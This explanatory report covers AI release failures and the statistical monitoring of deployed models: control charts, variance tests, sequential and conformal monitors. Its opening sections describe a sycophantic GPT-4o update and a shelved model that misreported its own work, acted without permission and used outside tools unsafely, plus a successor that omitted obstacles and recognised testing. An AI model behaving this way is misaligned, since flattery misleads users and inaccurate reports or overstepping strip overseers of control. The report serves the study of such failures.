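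The update came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

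The update replaced the existing version of GPT-4o for ChatGPT users generally. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used this model during the few days it was available.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test cases, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of everyone else, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, which no evaluation in the release process measured. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

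A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn better ratings of the same kind. If users rate flattery highly, a larger test only measures that preference more precisely. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, the evaluations were too noisy or did not cover the affected conditions.

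The increase in sycophancy was mainly a shift in the model's average behavior, and OpenAI published no measurements of how it varied between users. The effects may still have been uneven. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user made the problem worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Agreement also does more harm to users who are mistaken than to users who are right.

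OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised an early testing phase for volunteers. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used evaluations of deception mainly to track progress.

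### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI did cancel a release over deception, so the model's problems did not reach the public. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

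Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, says the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized task and stopping it from giving up too easily.

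That trade-off could affect the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A more persistent model may finish more tasks, which raises its average score, but also cause more of the rare, serious failures that come from exceeding its authority. OpenAI has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. It did describe a rise in the average level of two kinds of misbehavior. The tests could detect it because they measured both kinds directly, whereas the 2025 release process had no test for sycophancy.

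According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes wider changes since a security incident in July, including safety cases and safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

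A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

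### What company accounts can establish

Anthropic's first postmortem describes a single well-documented case, which is enough to show that a routing fault can concentrate harm on some users while evaluations miss it. But four cases cannot be used to estimate how often releases go wrong, because companies do not publish a full list of their releases or of the problems they fix quietly.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Users complained about all three releases that went ahead, so these problems were noticeable. A fault that affects few users, or produces wrong answers that look right, is less likely to lead to a postmortem. A commenter quoted by InfoQ similarly says that a person chatting with the model notices a drop in quality at once, but that in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Published accounts may therefore under-represent changes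 that mainly affect the spread of errors.

Nolan reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that the company was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that the problems had specific technical causes and that it does not deliberately degrade its models. The postmortem's dates and mechanisms support this explanation, but outsiders cannot inspect the serving system to check it. Users also said that Claude Code passes some work to a smaller model, Haiku, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs reveal when this happens. The postmortem does not address this issue.

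Outsiders can test a released model repeatedly, as a later section describes. They cannot test GPT-6.1 Astra, so they have only OpenAI's description of how it behaved and of the standard it failed to meet. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

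## Tracking the spread of errors when correct answers are known

When the correct answers for a deployed system's cases arrive, an operator can calculate the system's errors and track their spread. The usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to monitor factory production. It plots a statistic for each batch of cases over time, with limits that mark the statistic's normal range.

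### Building a control chart

An operator first chooses a reference period in which the system worked normally. iSixSigma's *Theoretical Control Limits for XBAR Charts* recommends including at least 20 batches. The operator calculates a statistic for each batch, such as the average error, and usually sets control limits three standard deviations of that statistic above and below its reference average. The operator then plots the statistic for each new batch and investigates any point outside the limits.

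Suppose a company checks 25 delivery-time forecasts a day. In the reference period, the errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the errors are independent, the daily average has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4 minutes, so limits set three standard deviations from zero are −1.2 and +1.2 minutes. As long as nothing changes, the daily average should fall outside these limits about once in 370 days.

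Some variation is therefore expected even in a stable system. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) use the quality-control term "common-cause" for this predictable variation and "special-cause" for an unexpected change. Their example of an acceptable level of variation is that predicted blood pressure should be within 5 mmHg of actual blood pressure 95% of the time. A specification like this limits both bias and spread. If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, their standard deviation can be at most about 2.6 mmHg.

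Suppose the standard deviation of the delivery errors rises from 2 to 3 minutes while their mean stays at zero. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the limits of ±1.2 are two standard deviations away instead of three. The chart of averages would signal on about 4.5% of days, or once in 22 days. The operator would probably then look for a bias, even though the mean error is still zero.

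A chart of the batch standard deviation detects the change much sooner. For a batch of n errors with average ē, this statistic is

s = √[Σ(e − ē)²/(n − 1)]

In the reference period, s averages just under 2 and has a standard deviation of about 0.29, which gives limits of roughly 1.1 and 2.8. After the change, s exceeds the upper limit on about 60% of days, so the first alarm usually comes within two days. Shifting all the errors by the same amount would leave s unchanged.

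iSixSigma recommends building the chart of spread first and the chart of averages only if the spread is stable. The reason is that the limits for the averages depend on the standard deviation within batches, so they mean little if it keeps changing.

### A running average of squared errors

Some systems produce too few cases to fill a batch each day. An operator can then update an estimate after every case:

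v(t) = a·e(t)² + (1 − a)·v(t − 1)

Here e(t) is the latest error and a is a weight between 0 and 1. A case k steps back has weight a(1 − a)^k, so older cases count less. With a = 0.1, the last seven cases carry about half the weight. MacGregor and Harris proposed charts of this kind in 1993 for processes that yield single observations.

The table starts from a reference variance of 4 and uses a = 0.1. It also shows a running average of the errors themselves, calculated the same way. From the fifth case on, the errors become larger but still cancel out.

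| Case | Error | Running average of errors | Running average of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 3.70 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.11 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 4.26 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.02 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.48 | 6.31 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.17 | 9.28 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.45 | 11.95 |
| 8 | −5 | −0.09 | 13.25 |

If errors are independent and normal, limits as strict as the usual three standard deviations are about ±1.4 for the running average of errors, and about 1.2 and 9 for the running average of squared errors. The average of squared errors crosses its limit at the sixth case, while the average error stays well within its limits throughout.

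The running average of squares follows the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias. If the variance stayed at 4, a new bias of 3 would also push the average towards 4 + 3² = 13. Zhang and Pintar (2013), in *SPC Charts for Detecting Shifts in Variance with Autocorrelated Data*, therefore advise checking a chart of the mean first, and treating the chart of squares as evidence about variance only if the mean is stable. MacGregor and Harris also proposed a running variance, which measures each error from a running average rather than a fixed value.

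Squaring also gives single large errors a lot of influence. In the example above, one error of 10 would raise v from 4 to 13.6 and trigger an alarm by itself. The operator may want this if large errors are especially harmful. A statistic that grows more slowly with error size is better for detecting whether errors in general have become more scattered. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses the square root of the error's absolute size, measured in standard deviations. This statistic is close to normally distributed even when very large errors are common.

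The chapter compares running averages of this statistic with a chart that plots each value separately. All the charts give a false alarm about once in 251 cases. If the standard deviation rises by 50%, the running average takes 20 cases on average to detect it, and the chart of separate values takes 103. For a rise of 32%, the figures are 33 and 158. In a simulation of 15 errors with a standard deviation 50% too high, the chart of the average error gives no signal. The chart of spread signals at the second observation, which was lucky given the average delay of about 20.

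Another example in the chapter shows why an operator needs both charts. For measurements of holes drilled in surgical tables, the chart of the mean crossed its limit at the ninth measurement and stayed outside. The chart of spread crossed its limit at the tenth but was back inside by the twelfth. The alarm about spread was a side effect of the shift in the mean.

### Correlated errors and uncertain limits

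The limits so far assume that errors are independent, but errors close together in time are often similar (autocorrelated), for example because they share the same weather or software fault. Autocorrelation makes the running average of squares swing more widely even when the variance is constant, so limits that ignore it cause too many false alarms.

Zhang and Pintar account for the correlation when setting the limits. In their example, each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the weight a is 0.05. Limits meant to contain the charted value 95% of the time are 0.52 and 1.64 times the normal variance. For independent values, the same formula gives narrower limits of 0.61 and 1.49. If those were used for the correlated series, the charted value would fall outside them about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

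A simulation tested the method on 600 values with a constant mean. The variance was 1 for the first 150 values, then 0.5, 2 and 1.5 for 150 values each. The chart of the mean gave almost no signals. The chart of squares detected the fall to 0.5 after 16 values and the rise to 2 after 13. In the last stretch it signalled only some of the time, because a variance of 1.5 lies inside the upper limit. Detecting increases of that size would require a smaller weight, which makes the chart steadier but slower to react.

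In larger simulations, Zhang and Pintar tried weights between 0.05 and 0.3. Only the chart with a weight of 0.05 always took longest, on average, to raise an alarm when nothing had changed. With larger weights, the chart could take longer to detect a real change than to give a false alarm. Detection was also much slower when the correlation between neighbouring values was 0.9.

An operator can remove predictable patterns before charting. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value of each observation from known influences, such as the season, and charting the remainder. To chart spread, the operator would also have to model the expected size of the errors. If winter forecast errors always have a variance of 9 and summer errors a variance of 1, dividing each squared error by its seasonal variance prevents an alarm every autumn. Temporary ARCH-type bursts are harder to handle because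 they don't follow a fixed schedule.

A chart's limits are also uncertain because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from the reference period. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that an estimate from 25 batches of four or five cases is too low half of the time, and more than 10% too low a tenth of the time. If the estimate is 10% too low, limits intended to be at three standard deviations are actually at 2.7, and false alarms come about once in 144 points instead of once in 370. The chapter describes how to resample the reference data repeatedly to find limits that will be wide enough 90% of the time. With 100 reference cases, this widened the limits of a chart of spread by about a third. Wider limits also delay the detection of real changes, so a longer reference period is better where the operator can get one.

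### Regression tests for unequal variance

A control chart can show when the spread changed, but several things may have changed at that time. Regression tests check whether the spread is related to variables such as the model version, the date and the type of input.

The Breusch–Pagan test, which Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan published in 1979, starts with an ordinary regression of the errors on those variables. This removes differences in the average error and leaves residuals. The analyst then squares the residuals and regresses the squares on the same variables. The R² of this second regression is the share of the variation in the squares that the variables explain. In a common form of the test that does not require normally distributed errors, the analyst multiplies R² by the number of cases, n, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom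 as there are variables.

Suppose a company has 1,000 errors from an old version, with a variance of 4, and 1,000 from a new one, with a variance of 5. Squared errors vary so much from case to case that the version explains only about 0.6% of their variation. With 2,000 errors and an R² of about 0.006, n × R² is about 12. If the variance were constant, n × R² would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time with three variables, so the test indicates unequal variance. The second regression also estimates that the new version adds about 1 to the variance when date and input type are held constant.

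The reliability of that estimate depends on how the company released the update. If everyone moved to the new version on the same day, the regression cannot reliably separate the update's effect from the effects of anything else that happened then. The regression can separate them if both versions ran side by side, as in a canary release.

Breusch and Pagan's test looks for variance that rises or falls steadily with a variable. It would miss errors that are small in the middle of the range and equally large at both ends. Halbert White's test covers such cases by adding the squares of the variables and the products of each pair, so the analyst does not have to know the form of the relation. The added terms make the test less sensitive. If the version and the input type each have two categories, White's test has seven terms instead of three, and the 5% threshold rises from 7.8 to 14.1. By chance,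 the four extra terms would add only about 4 to n × R², less than the rise in the threshold, so a real but modest difference is easier to miss.

The test can give a significant result even when random scatter has not increased. This can happen if the new version's forecasts are too high for some customers and too low for others, and the logs do not record which group each customer belongs to. The difference between the groups then adds to the measured variance, as in the earlier example of logs that omit the model version.

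Autocorrelation can also make equal variance look unequal. Suppose the 2,000 cases above came in groups of 20 a day, and the squared errors on the same day had a correlation of 0.1. The design effect, introduced earlier for counts of errors, is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. For variables that are the same for all cases on a day, such as the date or the version, the test statistic is about 2.9 times too large. Dividing the statistic of 12 by 2.9 gives about 4, well below the threshold of 7.8.

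Analysts who find unequal variance should also use White's robust standard errors, mentioned earlier, to test for differences in the average. These use each case's own squared residual instead of one pooled variance. For a regression on a single variable x with average x̄, the estimated variance of the slope is

Σ(x − x̄)²e² / [Σ(x − x̄)²]²

where e is the residual. Take a canary release in which the old version handles 900 cases with an error variance of 1 and the new one handles 100 with a variance of 9. The usual formula pools these into a variance of 1.8 and gives a standard error of 0.14 for the difference in average error. The robust formula gives 0.30. A difference of 0.4 minutes looks convincing at 2.8 standard errors by the usual formula, but is only 1.3 by the robust one. The basic robust formula still assumes independent cases, so data with daily clusters need a version that groups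 the residuals by day.

### Counts of failures

For yes-or-no errors, the batch statistic is usually the number or share of failures. Binomial limits assume a constant failure rate. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 cases a day and an average error rate of 5%, these limits are about 29 and 71 errors. If the daily rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about a third of days would fall outside these limits. The operator can widen the limits to match the variation in the reference period, but should also track that variation because it measures how unevenly failures arrive.

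In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie measured it for self-driving cars on public roads in California. Companies that test there report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover 479 of these between December 2017 and November 2019. For company m in month t, the model treats the count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for independent events, with mean

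exp(α_m + β_m t) × x_mt

where x_mt is the number of miles driven. The slope β_m is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate per mile, so a negative slope means improvement.

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. To check whether the monthly counts fit this pattern, the researchers squared the difference between each month's actual and predicted count, then divided the square by the predicted count. They added up the results and divided the total by the residual degrees of freedom (months minus fitted parameters). The resulting figure, called the dispersion, is about 1 if the counts vary as the model predicts. The researchers then multiplied the slopes' standard errors by the square root of the dispersion.

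| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion | Monthly slope | Adjusted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo's slope is 1.9 standard errors from zero before the adjustment, which suggests a slight improvement, but only 1.3 afterwards. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the adjustment. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, so the model has to account for mileage.

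The dispersion values are evidence about spread, not just the average. If Waymo drove in all 24 months and the trend was steady, a dispersion of 2.03 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Cruise's dispersion of 1.09 is within the range expected by chance.

Dispersion depends on the number of events as well as on how much the rate varies, so ranking the companies by it would be a mistake. If the rate has a relative standard deviation of c and the average count is μ, the dispersion is about 1 + μc². Assuming 24 months of driving for each company, Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its rate varied by roughly a third around the trend. Pony AI averaged fewer than two, so its rate must have varied by about 100% to produce a dispersion of 2.99, though that estimate is rough because there were so few events.

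The adjustment corrects the standard errors but doesn't explain the extra variation. Changes in routes, the mix of cars, or software updates could be responsible. The model has no term for the software version, so a sudden improvement from an update would show up as scatter around a smooth trend. Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

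### Control charts in hospitals

Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up teams to monitor their AI systems with control charts, as they already do for other parts of care. Most of the charts they describe track averages, although they note that standard charts have extensions for variance. In a simulated example, a model predicts blood pressure from a patient's earlier blood pressure and heart rate. The relation between these inputs and the outcome changes at the 30th patient, and the chart signals the change at the 35th. The example shows how quickly a chart can detect a large change in the average error, but it does not test a change in spread.

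Medical treatment can make correct predictions look like errors. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and staff treat the patient in time, the pressure stays normal and the prediction looks wrong. The model therefore appears to perform worse when staff respond better. Because these apparent errors occur only among patients with alerts, they can also look like an increase in the spread of errors. Withholding predictions from a random group of patients would solve the problem but raises ethical questions. Feng and colleagues found few studies of continuous monitoring on medical data, and most of those used simulations or a single private dataset.

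A more recent study did use control charts in routine care. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) monitored software that outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians correct the outlines, so the researchers used four geometric measures to compare each outline before and after correction. They collected 3,093 outlines in six months.

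The limits were two standard deviations from the mean, or the equivalent percentiles if the data were not normally distributed. The system reported an outlier when at least three of the four measures were outside their limits, a shift when nine consecutive values of any measure were on the same side of the target, and a drift when six consecutive values rose or fell. It found 93 outliers, 16 shifts and one drift. Twelve of the outliers were human errors.

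Four of the shifts involved the humerus, the upper arm bone. All four came after the hospital upgraded its treatment-planning software, which includes the outlining model, and clinicians noticed the same decline in their daily work. Outliers for the heart became less common after the upgrade. One update therefore seems to have made large corrections more frequent for one type of input and less frequent for another, which a single average over all organs could have hidden.

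The other 12 shifts were temporary and may have been false alarms. If each value is equally likely to fall on either side of the target, a run of nine on one side occurs about once in 511 values. In 3,093 outlines, this rate would produce about six false shifts if the four measures always moved together and up to 24 if they were independent. The hospital's rule ignored very small deviations, which lowers these numbers somewhat. The researchers did not test how often their system missed real changes or raised false alarms.

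The measures also describe the size of clinicians' corrections, not the variance of the model's errors. The hospital had told staff not to spend much time on corrections that made no clinical difference. A fall in corrections could therefore mean that the outlines had improved or that staff were checking them less carefully.

### Comparing two periods

A control chart follows a system continuously. An operator can also test whether a sample from before a certain date differs from one from after it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should base their monitoring on such two-sample tests because these have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.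 Their paper does not test the approach in a hospital, and it covers predictive models but not language models.

They describe tests for three kinds of change: a difference in the data, a fall in average performance greater than a tolerance chosen in advance, and a change in the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correctness (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one). The third test is the most relevant to spread because it can detect errors that have moved from one group to another even if the average is the same. With enough cases, it could detect the problem in the earlier example of five updates that harmed a tenth of users but left the average error rate at 5%.

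However, a change in the mix of patients also alters the joint distribution, so a positive result needs a follow-up comparison within each type of patient. Changes are also harder to detect when there are many patient characteristics, because there is less data for each combination of them.

For numerical errors, Dolin and colleagues list several tests that compare variances. The F-test divides one sample variance by the other, and Bartlett's test extends the comparison to several groups. Both assume that the errors are normally distributed. If the kurtosis is 9, as in the ARCH example, and each sample has 200 independent cases, an F-test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would give a false alarm roughly a third of the time. Levene's test is safer when errors aren't normal. It replaces each error with its absolute distance from the group's mean or median, then compares the groups' average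 distances.

All these tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Choosing the dates after looking at the data, or repeating a test every day until it gives a positive result, also invalidates the test's stated error rate. The next section covers tests that remain valid under continuous checking.

### Many charts and frequent updates

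Separate charts for each type of input, user group and measure make it easier to find a local change, but they also produce more false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm once in 370 points on average, an operator who adds a daily point to 100 charts will get a false alarm about every four days. Keeping the overall rate at once in 370 days would require limits of about 4.2 standard deviations instead of 3. A change that moved a statistic by three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on about 12% of days instead of 50%.

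Some compromises have smaller drawbacks. The radiotherapy study required three of its four measures to agree before reporting an outlier. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These methods suit an operator who can investigate a few false alarms.

After an update, an operator can keep the chart's limits from the old reference period or reset them using a new one. Keeping them shows whether the new version's errors are as scattered as the old version's, while resetting them shows whether the new version is stable compared with its own first weeks. Resetting makes sense after a deliberate change, and van Acht and colleagues note that they may have to update their limits after a known shift. But resetting after every update can hide a gradual decline like the bio-creep described earlier. For example,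 ten updates that each raise the error variance by 10% would leave it 2.6 times as high. An operator can still detect such a decline by also keeping a fixed limit, based on the original version or on the largest spread that users can tolerate.

Frequent updates may also leave too little time to build a new reference. Twenty daily batches take almost three weeks, so a company that updates its model every week would never finish. The company could instead keep running the old version on a small sample of cases and chart the difference between the two versions' squared errors. As in paired tests before release, much of the scatter would cancel out.

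The weeks just after an update are also when a fault is most likely. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a "head start" for charts that add up deviations and signal when the total passes a limit. After an adjustment, the total starts halfway to the limit instead of at zero. For a shift of one standard deviation in the mean, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 cases to 6.4, while the average number of cases between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. These figures are for a chart of the mean, but an operator could start a chart of spread in the same way.

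## Sequential tests that limit false alarms

Suppose an operator checks every morning whether a system's error rate has changed, using all the cases so far and a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The 5% applies to a single test. If the error rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 equally spaced tests and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

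In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed the problem with simulated data. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met this target when they checked it once. When they rechecked it as more cases arrived, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

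An operator can divide the 5% among all future tests, giving later tests smaller and smaller shares. One such rule leaves only 0.0003% for the 100th test. This limits false alarms but delays real ones, because it doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

Control charts allow occasional false alarms, such as one in 370 points. Sequential tests can instead limit the chance of raising any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Many of these tests do not require normally distributed errors.

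### Betting against the old error rate

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that a system's error rate is above 5%. Each error doubles her money, and each correct output costs her 1/19 of it. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1

so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, she loses money on average.

The operator raises an alarm if she ever reaches $20. Suppose she stops betting at that point. In a fair game, her average holding stays at $1 however long she plays, and it can never fall below zero. If she had a 6% chance of reaching $20, her average holding would eventually be at least $1.20, which is impossible. Her chance of ever reaching $20, and so of raising a false alarm, is therefore at most 5%. Jean Ville proved the general rule in 1939, that a player in such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying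 her stake by c. The rule holds whether the operator checks her total after every case or once a month.

If the error rate rises to 10%, her money typically grows by about 2% per case and reaches $20 after about 160 cases on average.

Statisticians call her money a test martingale, which is one kind of "e-process". The best bet is the probability of the data if something is wrong, divided by their probability if nothing is. In the example, this ratio is 10%/5% = 2 for an error and 90%/95% = 18/19 for a correct output. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ratio to stop AI agents whose tasks are going badly, based on scores that another model gives each step. The method has to estimate the ratio, so the game may not be exactly fair, and it sets the alarm threshold using past successful tasks instead of Ville's rule. On one dataset, stopping early preserved up to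 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

Betting can also be used to estimate the error rate. In this version, there is one imaginary gambler for every possible error rate, each betting that the true rate is something else. After each case, the operator rules out the rates whose gamblers have reached $20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single sample size chosen in advance, but it is narrower. One common confidence sequence extends about 3 standard errors on each side even at the sample size it is tuned for, compared with about 2 for an ordinary interval.

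### Testing for a harmful increase in loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor from these bounds. The operator chooses a loss, a number that scores how bad an output was, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is called the risk. Before deployment, the operator measures the loss on labelled test cases and calculates an upper bound U on the risk. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk that does not matter.

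Once the system is in use, the operator calculates a lower bound L_t on the running risk, which is the average risk over the first t cases. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

If the running risk has never risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

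Limiting false alarms makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation, 1,000 test cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With that margin, a measured error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound has to exceed 12.5% to trigger an alarm, so an error rate of 12% would probably never trigger one.

The advantage of testing for a rise in loss, rather than for any distribution shift, is that the test ignores harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, though the change looks mild to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm.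 Both experiments detected a rise in average loss, not a change in the spread of errors.

The running risk can be slow to reflect a recent change. If a system's error rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the running risk takes another 10,000 cases to reach 12.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a second version, which starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. This version guarantees only that false alarms are at least 1/δ steps apart on average, where δ is the false alarm rate of each test. A δ of 5% would guarantee just 20 steps, so the operator needs a much smaller value. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests whether the risk exceeds a limit at any single step.

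Correct answers can arrive late or in batches. A delay postpones the alarm but doesn't cause false ones, as long as the answers that arrive first are typical. Early answers are often atypical, however. A bank learns about some defaults within months but may wait years to learn that a loan was fully repaid.

### Combining a few correct answers with many predicted ones

Labels are often expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels predicted by a second model. The second model's mistakes would bias the estimate, so the method uses the few true labels to correct it:

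estimate = η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on labelled cases

Suppose η = 1 and the second model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, its labels imply an error rate of 7%, but the true rate there is 10%. The estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. The predicted losses cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is.

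A good second model also makes the estimate more precise. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and true and predicted error rates of 10%, the label alone gives an estimate with a variance of 0.09. If true and predicted errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.042. If they are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.186, which is worse than using the label alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using past data, so that the monitor relies less on a poor second model.

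The gains in the experiments were modest. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. When the deployed model supplied its own predicted labels and the loss was squared error, the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

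In another test, the researchers gave a small language model harder questions from step 200. The running risk passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. With adaptive η, the average alarm time ranged from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with GPT-4.1. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept. Lowering that chance would lengthen all these delays.

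Zhang and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the delay when the risk is already too high at the start. For small increases and the best choice of bet, it simplifies to

delay ≈ 2v × ln(1/δ)/Δ²

where v is the variance of the estimated loss at each step, Δ is the distance between the risk and the alarm limit, and δ is the allowed chance that the lower bound is ever wrong. With one case per step, v = 0.05 and δ = 5%, an excess of 1 percentage point takes about 3,000 cases to detect, and an excess of half a point takes about 12,000. The formula also shows that doubling the variance of the loss doubles the delay. A monitor of average loss can therefore become slower just when a system's errors become more scattered.

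### Ignoring harmless changes in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that bets on how unusual each error is. The monitor gives every case a score, such as the absolute size of its error, and calculates the share of reference cases with a score at least as high, called a conformal p-value (p). If nothing has changed, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A gambler who expects large errors can multiply her money by 1.5 − p on each case, so she gains 40% when p is 0.1 and loses 40% when it is 0.9.

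A standard test of this kind raises an alarm after any lasting change in the scores, even a harmless one. WATCH first reweights the reference cases to try to adapt to covariate shift. If half of the reference patients were under 60 but 80% of new patients are, each younger reference patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each older one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A second test, which uses only the inputs, determines when reweighting starts. An alarm from the main test then suggests either that the relation between inputs and answers has changed or that the new inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to work.

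Prinster and colleagues tested this on US medical spending data in which the inputs shifted mildly after 500 cases. The standard test raised an alarm, although the model's prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of outcomes. WATCH raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when the change in brightness was mild or moderate, but it did when the change was severe.

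They also compared its speed with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests after harmful concept drift. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, average of 20,000 cases to a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
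| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected the change more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, but the results were much closer under the weaker one. Part of the difference is probably that the strict version of their test uses a running average, and good performance before the change keeps that average low.

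Podkopaev and Ramdas had earlier criticized the standard conformal tests that WATCH builds on. In their simulations, these tests missed harmful changes that were present from the start, because the data were consistent with one another. The tests also detected slow drift poorly and reacted similarly to harmful and harmless drift. WATCH's reweighting addresses harmless covariate shift, but its false alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm can also mean that the weights are wrong.

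### Prediction intervals that widen as errors grow

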